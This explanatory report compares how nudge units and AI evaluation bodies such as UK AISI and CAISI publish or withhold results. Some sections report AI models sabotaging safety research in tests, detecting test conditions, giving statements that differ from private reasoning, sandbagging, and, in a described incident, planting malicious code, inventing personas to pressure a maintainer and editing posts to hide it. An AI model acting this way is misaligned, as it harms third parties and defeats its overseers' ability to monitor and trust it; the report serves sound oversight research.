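A larger argument about missing results broke out in 2022, after Stephanie Mertens and colleagues published a review of more than 200 nudge studies in January. They measured effects as d, the difference between two groups in standard deviations, which lets researchers compare outcomes as different as calories and savings. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. The average in the review was 0.43. Simonsohn and his co-bloggers criticised this figure in *Meaningless Means #1* (2022).

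Maximilian Maier and colleagues then reanalysed the data with a method that corrects for missing null results. Their average effect size was 0.04, close to zero, and they titled their paper "No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias".

That title was stronger than the analysis behind it. The Behavioral Scientist, a website, quoted Maier's team as saying that effects varied in almost every category they examined, so "some nudges might be effective" even where the average was not. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) makes this its main objection. The blog reran the method and found that true effects varied around the average with a standard deviation of about 0.3. If they followed a bell curve, roughly 30 percent of nudges would have an effect of more than 0.2, but about 20 percent would backfire by at least as much. That seems too many, which suggests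 that a bell curve describes nudge effects poorly.

Simonsohn and his colleagues doubt that the average effect is meaningful, whatever its size. The "environment" category in an earlier review, for instance, combined the supermarket bananas with stickers to refuse junk mail and a carbon fee for economists flying to a conference. The average of these wouldn't help a city that wants people to pay their water bills.

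The nudge units' trials are less open to this criticism. As DellaVigna and Linos point out, almost all of them tested a change in how a government communicates with the public, and all measured an outcome that the agency or city cared about. The average effect across the full set of trials was clearly above zero, so it is wrong to read the reanalysis as showing that nudges do not work. But that effect was much smaller than the average in published nudge studies.

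DellaVigna and Linos think 1.4 points is probably a lower limit on what behavioural science can achieve. Nudge units rarely get to change defaults, which tend to have larger effects, and an agency that has tested several letters can keep the best one. This second reason holds only if the agency does keep one, and American cities dropped nearly three-quarters of the nudges they tested.

The effects of nudges can also shrink for reasons unrelated to hidden results. *Scaling Nudges* (2025) notes that their impact at scale has been smaller than people expected and examines two possible causes. One is baseline motivation, or how keen people already are to do what the nudge encourages. The other is substitution, where people do more of one thing and less of another. The US Treasury's collection letter may be an example, since it led more people to pay online without clearly increasing the number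 who paid.

Practical constraints may play a part as well. DellaVigna and Linos asked researchers to rate, from 1 to 5, how close their final design was to the one they had wanted. Academics averaged 4 and nudge units averaged 3. A weaker design can produce a weaker effect, but the survey could not show that this had happened.

### What OES and BETA promise to publish

OES has the strictest published rules of the three units. Its staff described them in the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *OES Evaluation Policy* and in guidance on its website. A trial goes through these steps:

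1. OES and the agency agree on the question and on the outcome they will measure. The trial goes ahead only if it has enough statistical power to detect an effect that would matter for policy.
2. A colleague from outside the project checks the computer code that assigns people to groups.
3. Before working with the data, the team writes an analysis plan that fixes the main outcomes and the methods. It puts a date on the plan and posts it online.
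4. The team presents its first analysis to the rest of the staff, who look for mistakes and for other explanations.
5. A second analyst repeats the analysis with new code, without having seen the first results, and the two settle any differences.
6. OES publishes the findings, including null results and those that go against its own expectations.

The final report also separates the analyses the team planned from those it thought of later. This matters because anyone who tries enough comparisons will eventually find one that looks like a success. Office of Evaluation Sciences staff treat unplanned findings only as suggestions for further research.

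Two other rules help prevent agencies from suppressing null results. OES decides whether to release its findings, and it keeps a public record of every evaluation it has fielded. The record lets outsiders notice when a trial began but its results were never published. Otherwise, OES could quietly abandon a trial that was going badly and still truthfully say that it had published every completed one.

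The Office of Evaluation Sciences (OES) seems to have kept its promise to publish, since DellaVigna and Linos confirmed that it had made all its trial results public. Its rule on analysis plans is newer, and when they wrote, OES had only recently begun to post one for every project. In late 2025 a Californian state body included OES's statement of these rules, *Open Science Principles in Practice* (2025), in its board papers as an example.

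There is some evidence that the rules do not catch everything. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research*, tested the combined results of OES and BIT's American office and found signs of selective reporting. This can happen even when no trial is missing. If a team measures several outcomes and decides afterwards which is most important, the trial stays on the list but looks more successful than it was. DellaVigna and Linos used whichever outcome the plan or the trial report named as the main one, so any such choice would have affected their results too.

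Maier and colleagues also read the analysis plans that OES had posted. They found several examples of excellent practice, but many plans and reports were not detailed enough for an outsider to rule out unintentional bias. Their statistical evidence is only suggestive, and the earlier check found no drop at the threshold. Still, the true average for the two units could be somewhat below 1.4 points.

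BETA, the Australian unit, makes a similar promise with more exceptions. On its website, BETA says it aims to pre-register its evaluations and publish the full results "whenever possible". *Applying behavioural science to public policy*, a set of slides by its senior adviser, Greenwell (2022), calls this "publication by default". Neither phrase specifies who can grant an exception or on what grounds. A partner agency that helped pay for a trial and dislikes the result might well ask for one.

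BETA's practice can fall short of its aim, as it did in a trial of redesigned electricity bills. BETA's *Electricity information to fit the bill* (2025) says the team did not publicly pre-register the trial. The team emailed the analysis plan to its academic advisers on 7 September 2018, nine days after the trial began but before it had received any data. This does not meet the definition of pre-registration in the UK government guidance *Transparency in Government Evaluation Research*, which requires recording a plan publicly before collecting data. But the email gave people outside the team a dated copy of the plan, so they could have detected any later change to the main outcome.

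BETA has continued to publish plans, including its *Pre-analysis plan* (2026) for a survey experiment on parental leave. It has also released at least one result that its partners may not have wanted. The trial found that hiding applicants' names from managers shortlisting candidates for government jobs did not help women or ethnic minorities. It appears in a list of BETA reports at Harvard University, where BETA's former research director Michael Hiscox works. These individual cases cannot show how many BETA trials remain unpublished.

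### Could BIT's clients block publication?

BIT's American office followed many of the same procedures as OES. DellaVigna and Linos report that the office recorded every trial's design, power calculation and result in an internal register, whatever the trial found, and that colleagues checked the analysis code. The main difference was that OES also made all its results public.

The British team's public record is less complete. Maynard and Munafò (2018) searched BIT's website in October 2017 for their paper *Nudging transparent behavioural science and policy*. By then BIT had run over 300 randomised trials, but they found only 30 academic and 39 policy publications. Eleven of the academic publications had appeared in journals, and only one of those had a study protocol on the website.

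These figures do not mean that BIT hid more than 200 trials, because one report can cover several trials and some trials were probably too recent to have been written up. BIT's 2012 paper on fraud, error and debt, for example, covered eight. But few studies had a public protocol, so outsiders had no list of trials to check against the publications. Maynard and Munafò concluded that BIT had publication bias and that nobody could tell how much.

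It is not clear from the public record whether a client could stop BIT from publishing. Maynard and Munafò mention no formal veto, and BIT does not appear to have published the terms of its contracts. There is indirect evidence that clients had a say. Maynard and Munafò were responding to a review of BIT's work by Michael Sanders, Veerle Snijders and Michael Hallsworth, who had worked on its trials. The three wrote that BIT and its partners might disagree about the "timing, framing and conclusions" of a publication. They also described senior officials as especially worried about handing over data, even anonymous data.

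Maynard and Munafò feared that a client might decide on a conclusion before seeing the results. They proposed awarding bronze, silver and gold badges to clients that allowed BIT to publish its plan in advance, then its data, then a summary of the results. They aimed the badges at clients because they thought BIT had tried to become more open but its partners had arguably held it back. The proposal suggests that BIT was not free to publish whatever it liked.

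Clients did not always object to a null result. In 2017 BIT staff and academic colleagues published a trial of methods to make people in Guatemala more honest on their tax returns. None of the methods worked, and the researchers reported this in the article's title.

BIT's American office may have had less reason than most consultancies to hide disappointing results from its clients. Its managers told DellaVigna and Linos that contracts with cities fixed the number of trials in advance. Across both American units, partners whose first trial had a larger effect also showed no clear tendency to run more trials afterward. The British team worked for a wider range of clients, and there is no similar evidence on whether it lost business after null results.

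### Who buried the null results

A null result can go unseen because someone suppresses it, because the people who ran the trial never write it up, or because they post it where hardly anyone looks.

There is little evidence that nudge units deliberately suppressed null results. Neither DellaVigna and Linos nor Maynard and Munafò describe a case in which a unit or its client blocked one. The two American registers also contain as many results just short of statistical significance as one would expect, which suggests that nobody removed the failures. But these units had agreed to let researchers see everything. A unit that had suppressed results would probably have refused, so their good record is weak evidence about other units.

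Failure to write up results was much more common, partly because of the time it takes. In a survey by DellaVigna and Linos, academics reported spending an average of almost eight months analysing and writing up a trial that reached a journal. OES spent about three months and BIT's American office just over one. Once a city knows whether its letter worked, it has little reason to pay for the extra six or seven months that a journal article would take. Sanders and his colleagues at BIT wrote that clients were likely to see publication as "a luxury".

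This explains why trials go unpublished, but not why the unpublished ones would be those with null results. A busy team has to choose which trials to write up, and naturally starts with those that journals want. DellaVigna and Linos (2020) found signs of this selection in the 16 American trials that became academic papers. The published record can therefore mislead even if nobody intends to deceive.

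OES's null results were public but easy to miss. OES publishes short summaries for officials on its website, while researchers who review the evidence mostly search academic papers. One of the two reviews behind the journal sample started from over 2,000 papers with "nudge" or "nudging" in the title, abstract or keywords. That search would not have found a one-page summary of a collection letter trial on a government website.

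Even specialists seem to have missed these results. Before releasing their findings, DellaVigna and Linos asked 66 academics and 28 nudge unit staff to guess the average effect in the units' trials. The academics' median guess was 4 points, nearly three times the true figure. The staff, who had seen ordinary trials fail, had a median guess of just under 2 points. Most of the academics knew nudging mainly from journals. They could not have worked out the exact answer, because some of BIT's American results were not public, but the OES results were already online and would have brought them closer.

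On this evidence, null results were missing mainly from academic research, where a nudge without a significant effect had perhaps a tenth of the usual chance of being seen. Researchers who never wrote up their null results and editors who rejected them share the blame, in proportions the model cannot estimate. OES did not hide its null results. BIT's American office left most of its results out of academic journals, but it kept them all and gave them to researchers who asked.

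BIT ran hundreds of trials in Britain, published a minority of them in a form that outsiders could check, and made some of its boldest claims about the successes. The case against it there is unproven, because it is unknown whether the unpublished trials failed more often than the published ones. Finding out would require a complete register like the one its American office shared. BETA has good rules, but the evidence that it follows them is weaker. Both teams could settle these questions by publishing a list of every trial they have started, with the result of each.

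## What AI evaluation bodies publish and withhold

Nudge researchers mostly failed to publish trials that found no effect. An AI evaluation body may instead be tempted to withhold findings that a model has a dangerous capability, because publishing them can embarrass the developer and might help someone misuse the model. A finding of no dangerous capability pleases the developer and gives attackers no useful information. If testers released only harmless and welcome results, AI models would look safer than they are.

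AISI does not fit this prediction well, since several of its best-known reports are alarming. CAISI has been more selective. In June 2026 the White House reportedly told it to stop releasing evaluations. CAISI has since published several evaluations of Chinese models, but none devoted to a new American one.

### How much should a null result reassure?

Suppose experts think there is a 30 percent chance that a new model can carry out a certain kind of cyber-attack. Imagine 100 such models, 30 of which have the ability, and a test that never gives a false alarm. If the test detects the ability 60 percent of the time, it finds 18 of the 30 and misses 12. The 70 models without the ability also produce null results, so 12 of the 82 models with null results (about 15 percent) can carry out the attack. If the test detects the ability 90 percent of the time, it misses only 3, and the share falls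 to 3 in 73, or about 4 percent.

In general, if p is the chance before testing and s is the share of capable models that the test catches, the chance that a model has the capability despite a null result is:

p × (1 − s) / (1 − p × s)

In either case, testers could truthfully report that they found no sign of the capability. To judge that finding, readers need some idea of the test's catch rate. Repeating a weak test may not help much, because a poor prompt or a missing tool will limit the model's performance both times. If misses were purely random, a second run of the 60 percent test that also found nothing would cut the remaining risk from 15 percent to about 6 percent.

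Nobody knows the catch rate of a real capability test, but limiting the testing time or the amount of text a model can process clearly lowers it. UK AISI and the security company Irregular found that evaluators have to let recent models process large amounts of text before they can see how good the models are at hacking. Anthropic acknowledged that the most worrying behaviour of Claude Mythos Preview appeared only in later, monitored use inside the company, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. A test lasting a week or two before release could easily miss behaviour like that.

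Testers can estimate what share of incidents their method catches by checking whether it finds the ones they already know about. After four incidents in which Claude reached the open internet during security tests, Anthropic searched its records for others. An automated first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. This result is better evidence than a search with no known cases could provide, but with only four, a method that caught just half of such incidents would still find them all about one time in sixteen.

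### What AISI tells developers, officials and the public

The AI Security Institute (AISI) gives its fullest findings to people who can act on them, starting with the developer. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says the findings also inform its dealings with national security partners and foreign counterparts. Even the developer may not receive every finding, because in 2024 AISI was still working out how to share those that touched on national security.

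The public gets much less. UK AISI said in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) that it aimed to publish "a select portion" of its results, leaving out proprietary, sensitive or security-related information. It keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can manipulate the tests. Later that year, Ilott and Leung wrote that the institute could not release all its results because they often contained sensitive material.

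AISI also refuses to certify models. Its 2024 policy says its tests do not cover every aspect of safety, its feedback comes with no guarantee of accuracy, and it is not responsible for a company's decision to release. This is sensible, since even a 4 percent chance of a serious capability would be a poor basis for a safety certificate. The refusal also makes it harder for a company to advertise a null result as government approval.

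Only named people inside AISI have access to each test, and staff use code names for the companies and the testing exercises. Research directors and outside advisers can comment on the draft report before the testers receive the model. AISI's public descriptions of its process leave out whether a developer can see a report before publication and ask for changes, and which official gives final approval. While letting developers correct factual errors would be harmless, letting them negotiate the conclusions would raise the same concern as the influence of BIT's clients over its publications.

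In its first two years, UK AISI published little about individual models. It had tested more than 30 by October 2025, but its blog listed only two stand-alone reports, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, both written with its American counterpart. It had also released a snapshot of results from four models in May 2024, and companies disclosed some of its other findings themselves. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, was AISI's first public analysis of trends across those two years of testing.

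AISI published more in 2026, and much of it was bad news. It reported a significant improvement in Mythos Preview's ability to complete multi-step cyber-attacks in simulations, then found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish one of those simulations from start to end. On 28 September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers without authorisation in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

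So AISI does not seem to routinely hide alarming results. It may even have a reason to favour them, because the Mythos findings greatly improved its standing with ministers. Outsiders cannot tell whether it is more likely to publish alarming or reassuring results without knowing what the unpublished tests found.

### Two studies of sabotage

AISI has also published null results, including some from tests of whether a model would secretly undermine AI safety research. It released early findings in November 2025, and *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) gave a full account. The researchers tested GPT-5 and three Anthropic models: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5.

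Each tested model played a research assistant inside an AI company. A typical task was to help make another model less inclined to resist being replaced. In some versions, the tested model was helping to change itself. A second AI model played the human user and supplied the results of any software tools. The tested model could sabotage the work, for example by choosing a monitoring system that would miss the behaviour it was meant to detect.

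An automated grader flagged a few possible cases of sabotage. The researchers read a sample of these and judged every one a false alarm, usually because the model had given a reasonable explanation for a poor choice. They therefore reported no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models. They also found that Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often openly refused to help, objecting, for instance, that they should not take part in their own training.

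The null result was weaker for GPT-5 than for the other models. Souly and colleagues could read the full written reasoning of Anthropic's models but not GPT-5's, so they had less chance of noticing a hidden plan or a suspicion that the task was a test. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36 percent of cases when it reasoned before answering, compared with 17 percent for the early Opus 4.5. The researchers never saw GPT-5 mention this, but it may have done so in reasoning they could not read.

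The researchers wrote that they might miss a model that sabotaged research only when it was very confident it would not be caught. This is a more serious problem than low statistical power in a nudge trial, because an AI model could behave well because it suspects a test, while taxpayers who receive an experimental letter do not usually pay on time to mislead the researchers.

UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, published in April 2026, extended the work to 297 scenarios and four newer Anthropic models. Again no model began sabotaging research unprompted, and the two newest, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, almost never refused to help.

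The institute also ran a harder test, in which it gave each model a record of work where an AI, apparently the model itself, had begun to sabotage the research, and checked whether the model continued. Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7 percent of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4 percent, Opus 4.6 in 3 percent and Opus 4.7 in none. When Mythos Preview continued, its private reasoning differed from its statements to the user in 65 percent of cases, compared with 5 to 8 percent for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6.

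This second test makes the first null result more informative, although continuing someone else's sabotage is not the same as starting it. AISI acknowledged that all four models could reliably tell its scenarios from real use when asked, and that it had tried only a limited range of situations. Readers can discount the result accordingly, but they still don't know how often the tests would catch a model that does sabotage research. To estimate this, AISI could train a model to sabotage research and measure how often testers who did not know about the training caught it. It has done similar work on "sandbagging", where a model deliberately performs badly in a test, by comparing ten ways of detecting it.

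### When AISI's own test went wrong

AISI has published bad news about itself as well as about models. On 28 July 2026, three months after the second sabotage study, its security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They traced the data to an incident that made the institute pause its riskiest cyber tests. AI agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

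In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the change in public, the model edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

AISI admitted several mistakes. As models improved, it had been too slow to reconsider whether to give agents open internet access. Nobody was monitoring the runs live. Some instructions contained errors that made the task look impossible to complete within its limits. The institute warned GitHub, the website that hosted the project, before publishing, and planned an outside review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

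UK AISI could not be certain when Mythos 5 understood that it was acting in the real world, and could not yet estimate how likely such behaviour was outside tests. On 23 October the institute published a further investigation into why the model had attacked, which also drew wider lessons about model behaviour and oversight.

These reports show that a model can misbehave in a situation nobody designed as a test of its behaviour. They do not show that the April null result was wrong, because Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 are different models and sabotaging research is a different kind of misbehaviour.

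AISI deserves some credit for publishing them, although it could hardly have kept the incident secret because GitHub and at least one of the model's targets already had evidence of it. A post from April 2026 is better evidence of openness, because AISI could easily have said nothing. The post described how an AI agent in one of the institute's closed test environments had worked out AISI's name, inferred a staff member's identity and pieced together some of the institute's research activity.

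### How CAISI was told to stop

In late 2024 CAISI's predecessor and AISI published joint evaluations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. After the US body became CAISI in June 2025, its published evaluations of named models were mostly of Chinese ones. In September 2025 CAISI reported that models from DeepSeek trailed American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. It also warned that the DeepSeek models' censorship and weak security could endanger users and American national security. In November 2025 CAISI evaluated Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release.

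On 1 May 2026 CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. The model was the strongest Chinese model CAISI had assessed, but was about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

Four days later CAISI announced new testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports. In the same announcement CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to the Miami Herald, but it had published only a handful of them.

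On 9 June the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports. One of the officials was Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whose office later asked companies to withhold models from AISI. The pause was to last while the administration implemented that month's executive order, and CAISI would continue testing models and working with other agencies. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story.

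The stated reason for the pause was security, as officials were increasingly worried that people could use advanced models such as Mythos to carry out cyber-attacks or develop biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman did not address the pause directly, saying only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI plans.

The order also moved some control over information to the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence. Its director may decide when to share the classified assessments with developers and researchers, as Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, noted in a letter of 26 June.

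Budd (2026) addressed his letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. He accepted that the NSA's expertise was essential and that foreign governments might steal or sabotage American technology. But he argued that public findings help American researchers and companies improve, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid insecure Chinese models. He asked the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". His office made the request public four days later in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026).

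That phrase left the decision with the officials who had reportedly ordered the pause. The letter is still notable because Budd supported the administration's aims but thought it was withholding too much.

### What CAISI has published since

The silence ended after less than six weeks, when CAISI (2026) released an assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI found that it might resist attempts to hijack it or bypass its safeguards better than other Chinese open-weight models, but noted that people running their own copy could still get round those safeguards. CAISI used both its own tests and scores that Z.ai had reported.

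*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared six days later, a week after Moonshot AI released the model and shortly before it was due to become available for download. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company systems on its own if someone gave it initial access and told it to, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

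NIST, CAISI's parent agency, also lists an assessment of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. The later entries are guidance on handling incidents during AI tests and a draft on measuring how much AI helps people perform tasks, which is open for comment until February 2027. CAISI had a new name by the time these entries appeared, because the Trump administration had officially renamed AI "Super Intelligence", according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* confirms that CAISSI is the same body.

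Either the June instruction never covered Chinese models or officials soon relaxed it. Budd's letter may have had some effect, given the timing, but no official has said so. The new reports still include American models, though mainly for comparison. The Kimi K3 assessment gives average scores for "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" but doesn't name them in the text.

This pattern has innocent reasons. Anyone can examine an open-weight model, so CAISI needs no agreement with its maker and reveals few secrets by publishing the results. Its remit also includes comparing American and foreign systems. But CAISI is also charged with helping to secure American dominance of international standards, which gives it a reason to publish results in which American models do better. Readers cannot check the comparison properly while most of its results on American models remain unpublished.

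CAISI has also stopped publishing some of its findings on Chinese models. In August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained that it no longer published results on propaganda and censorship, which Trump's AI plan had directed it to study and, where appropriate, publish (Khanna, 2026). He also asked the commerce secretary why CAISI had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies. CAISI was in a weak position to resist any pressure to withhold information, because it had lost one leader in April, after four days, and another in July.

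### The framework that stayed secret

The administration has withheld its testing rules from the public as well as its results. The June order required a framework by 1 August 2026 for deciding which models the government should see before release. A White House official told Semafor that the framework was ready on time, and the administration presented it to companies on 4 August. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among those present. The White House had no plans to publish the framework.

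Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected that the most important technology in the world could not have "secret, voluntary rules". Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that a company that had not been briefed would struggle to decide whether to take part. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the public still did not know which models the framework covered, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

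Keeping rules secret is harder to justify than keeping test results secret, because a detailed result might help an attacker, while a list of the steps a company must follow rarely would. Some thresholds could be sensitive, because a developer might train a model to score just below them. The administration could have removed those thresholds and published the rest.

The arrangement also makes mistakes harder to catch. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) observes that the NSA's director both helps set the classified standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no outside check. OES, by contrast, uses a second analyst even for its letter trials.

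### Why stay silent?

Security is the strongest reason for withholding results, because a description of how a model helped to design a pathogen could be dangerous for years. But security does not justify withholding everything about hacking or weapons. In February 2026 AISI published a new automated method for breaking the best-defended AI systems, presumably because it judged that the warning would help developers more than the idea would help attackers.

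The American case for secrecy is also inconsistent. The Kimi K3 report publicly disclosed that a model soon to be available for download could attack weakly defended companies and that its safeguards would not stop it. An attacker could use that information more easily than a similar finding about an American model that its maker can monitor and switch off. A defender of the policy could reply that American models are more powerful, and that attackers could learn about Kimi K3 by trying it.

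Commercial confidentiality is a good reason to say nothing about a model before its launch, when even its existence may be secret. After the launch, a company can still reasonably keep details of its training or safeguards confidential, but not the fact that a government tested the model.

Embarrassment is harder to detect because nobody gives it as a reason for withholding. AISI has published its own errors, as well as critical findings about the companies it depends on, which counts against embarrassment as a general explanation for what it withholds. There is less evidence about Washington. Forlini could not establish whether the White House kept its framework secret for national security or because it did not want outside experts to comment.

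Diplomacy could also affect what both bodies publish. AISI needs American companies and, since September 2026, has also had reason to worry about the White House. Yet it published its critical finding on GPT-6 Astra four days after news broke that the White House had asked companies to withhold models from AISI. Security is a poor explanation for why CAISI stopped reporting on whether Chinese chatbots repeat party propaganda, because such a report would not help anyone build a weapon. CAISI may have wanted to avoid friction with Beijing, but there is no direct evidence for this.

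These motives would lead officials to hide different things. A tester worried about security or trade secrets needs to withhold methods and details, but can usually reveal how many tests it ran. A tester worried about embarrassment would also want to hide the number of bad results. If a government won't release even basic totals, outsiders have some reason to doubt that security is its only concern.

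### Which nudge-unit rules would transfer?

OES's rules against selective publication mostly cover what it must record and who decides what to release. AI evaluation bodies could adopt many of these rules without revealing dangerous details.

| Rule | What AI testers do now | What security or commercial confidence would still forbid |
|---|---|---|
| Record the plan before testing | AISI does this internally | Publishing the tasks and scoring rules, or naming an unreleased model |
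| Keep a public record of every test | AISI and CAISI have announced occasional totals | Entries that reveal an unreleased model |
| Publish null results as well as others | AISI publishes some | Details that reveal which weaknesses the testers looked for |
| Let the testing body decide what to publish | The White House reportedly overruled CAISI | Release of classified material without approval |

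Advance registration would be the easiest practice for AISI to adopt, because the institute already writes its plans before testing. It could give a dated copy of each plan to security-cleared people outside the institute, much as BETA sent one to its academic advisers. It could also publish a digital fingerprint of the plan, a short code that changes if anyone alters the document. Either method would let a checker confirm later that the testers had not changed the threshold after seeing the score, without making the test public.

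A public count would address a different problem, selective publication. Suppose a body tests 100 models, finds a dangerous capability in 27, and publishes all 73 null results but only 9 of the bad ones. Readers will see danger in 11 percent of the reports, when the true figure is 27 percent. A yearly count of the tests that did and did not raise serious concerns would reveal the gap. Quarterly figures would be riskier, because if AISI had tested only one model in three months, readers could guess which one had caused concern.

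The available totals are too vague for this. We cannot tell from CAISI's figure of "more than 40 evaluations" how many models it tested, since one model may have gone through several evaluations. We also cannot tell how many evaluations ended badly.

Evaluation bodies could publish more if they waited longer to do it. AISI has estimated that the best open-weight models match the hacking ability of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap persists, keeping a closed model's score secret for years would protect very little, because attackers could soon download a model that hacks as well. A body could promise to publish a short result for each model a year after launch unless it gave a specific reason for waiting longer. That would be too late for most customers, but researchers could still check the body's record, including whether models it had found harmless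 turned out to be dangerous.

Publishing null results would help only if each one came with an account of how hard the testers had tried. Readers need to know how long the test lasted, how much computing power the model could use, whether its safeguards were off and whether testers could read its reasoning. Without these details, readers cannot tell whether a null result leaves a risk of 15 percent or 4 percent. Most of the details would reveal little about the tasks.

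These promises would mean little if somebody else could cancel them. OES decides whether to release its findings, but CAISI reportedly had to stop when the White House told it to. A security agency will always need the power to remove dangerous passages, but it could remove them one at a time, giving a written reason for each that a cleared outsider could review. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a related check for the NSA's standards, using existing government-funded research centres with secure facilities.

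Developers could also object to a strict publication rule. OES can turn away partners that refuse to share results, but AISI cannot reasonably turn away the maker of a dangerous model, so under a voluntary system such a rule might lose it the access it most needs. Yearly totals would be a safer start because they expose no single company.

Some material should stay secret however good the rules are, including working instructions for weapons, unrepaired security flaws, methods for defeating safeguards that developers have not yet fixed, and test questions intended for reuse. Nudge units had almost nothing of this kind to protect. For example, the worst likely outcome of OES publishing a failed collection letter was that another agency would copy it.

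## How the British nudge unit was sold

The British government gave up its ownership of BIT in two stages. In February 2014 it passed most of the shares to BIT's staff and the charity Nesta, and in December 2021 it sold its remaining shares to Nesta for £6.6 million. Over those eight years BIT grew from a team of 16 into a consultancy with more than 250 staff. Leaving government made much of that growth possible, especially abroad, but it also made BIT harder for the public to check. A nudge unit inside government has few secrets to protect, but BIT acquired some when it became a company.

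### The first deal

On 1 May 2013 the Cabinet Office opened a competition for a commercial partner to co-own BIT. In the announcement, *Government launches competition to find a commercial partner*, ministers called BIT the first policy unit to spin off from central government. They promised a profit-making joint venture and said BIT's staff had driven the process and would keep running the organisation.

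Nesta won, although it was a charity and had been a public body until a few years earlier. The new company began trading on 4 February 2014. All 16 staff left the Cabinet Office, according to Civil Society's *Nesta invests in Cabinet Office 'nudge unit' spin-out* (2014). David Halpern, who had run the team in government, became chief executive.

The government held 35 percent of the nudge unit, the employees 35 percent and Nesta 30 percent, according to the audited figures in the Cabinet Office's *Annual Report and Accounts 2013-14* (2014). The split was the same a year later. Press reports gave other figures. Behavioral Scientist's *UK’s Behavioral Insights Team Leaves Government, Launches Joint Venture* gave the government, the staff and Nesta a third each. Daily Research News' *Government's Nudge Unit Spun-Off as Separate Mutual Firm* (2014) also reported equal thirds, but later in the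 same article put the government's stake at 30 percent.

Nesta provided £1.9 million in financing and services. Most of this seems to have gone into the new company rather than to the government, although newspapers described the deal as a sale for nearly £2 million. The Cabinet Office's accounts for that year record £38.2 million from a transfer of shares in AXELOS, another of its joint ventures, but no similar receipt for BIT.

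The company also started with a guaranteed customer. Under the terms in the Cabinet Office's *‘Nudge Unit’ forming mutual joint venture* (2014), BIT would keep working for the Cabinet Office at the level of its existing programme. A separate framework agreement would let any British public body hire the team directly. BIT could work for foreign governments and charities, and for businesses if the project had a social purpose. The Cabinet Office, Nesta and BIT's managers would have seats on the board.

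### Why BIT left

Everyone involved gave outside demand as the main reason for the sale. Halpern told the *Guardian* that British taxpayers had no reason to pay for BIT's work for the White House. But BIT could charge such clients without leaving government, and it had begun to do so. The Cabinet Office recorded £668,000 in income from BIT's services in 2013–14 and none the year before.

Finding people to do the work was probably harder. Ministers were proud of having cut the civil service by 17 percent since the 2010 election, to its smallest size since the Second World War, so they could not easily have let one team in the Cabinet Office quadruple, as BIT did within about a year of leaving. A company could also set its own salaries. There is less direct evidence that pay was a motive, though BIT's critics soon complained about what its directors earned.

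The spin-out also suited Francis Maude, the Cabinet Office minister, who was promoting "mutuals", organisations that leave the public sector and are at least partly staff-owned. Nearly 100 were trading by spring 2014, delivering about £1.5 billion of public services between them. The Independent's *Whitehall sells pioneering ‘Nudge Unit’ for £2m* reported that ministers hoped eventually to move up to one in six civil servants into the private sector. BIT was tiny by comparison, but its fame made it a good advertisement for the policy.

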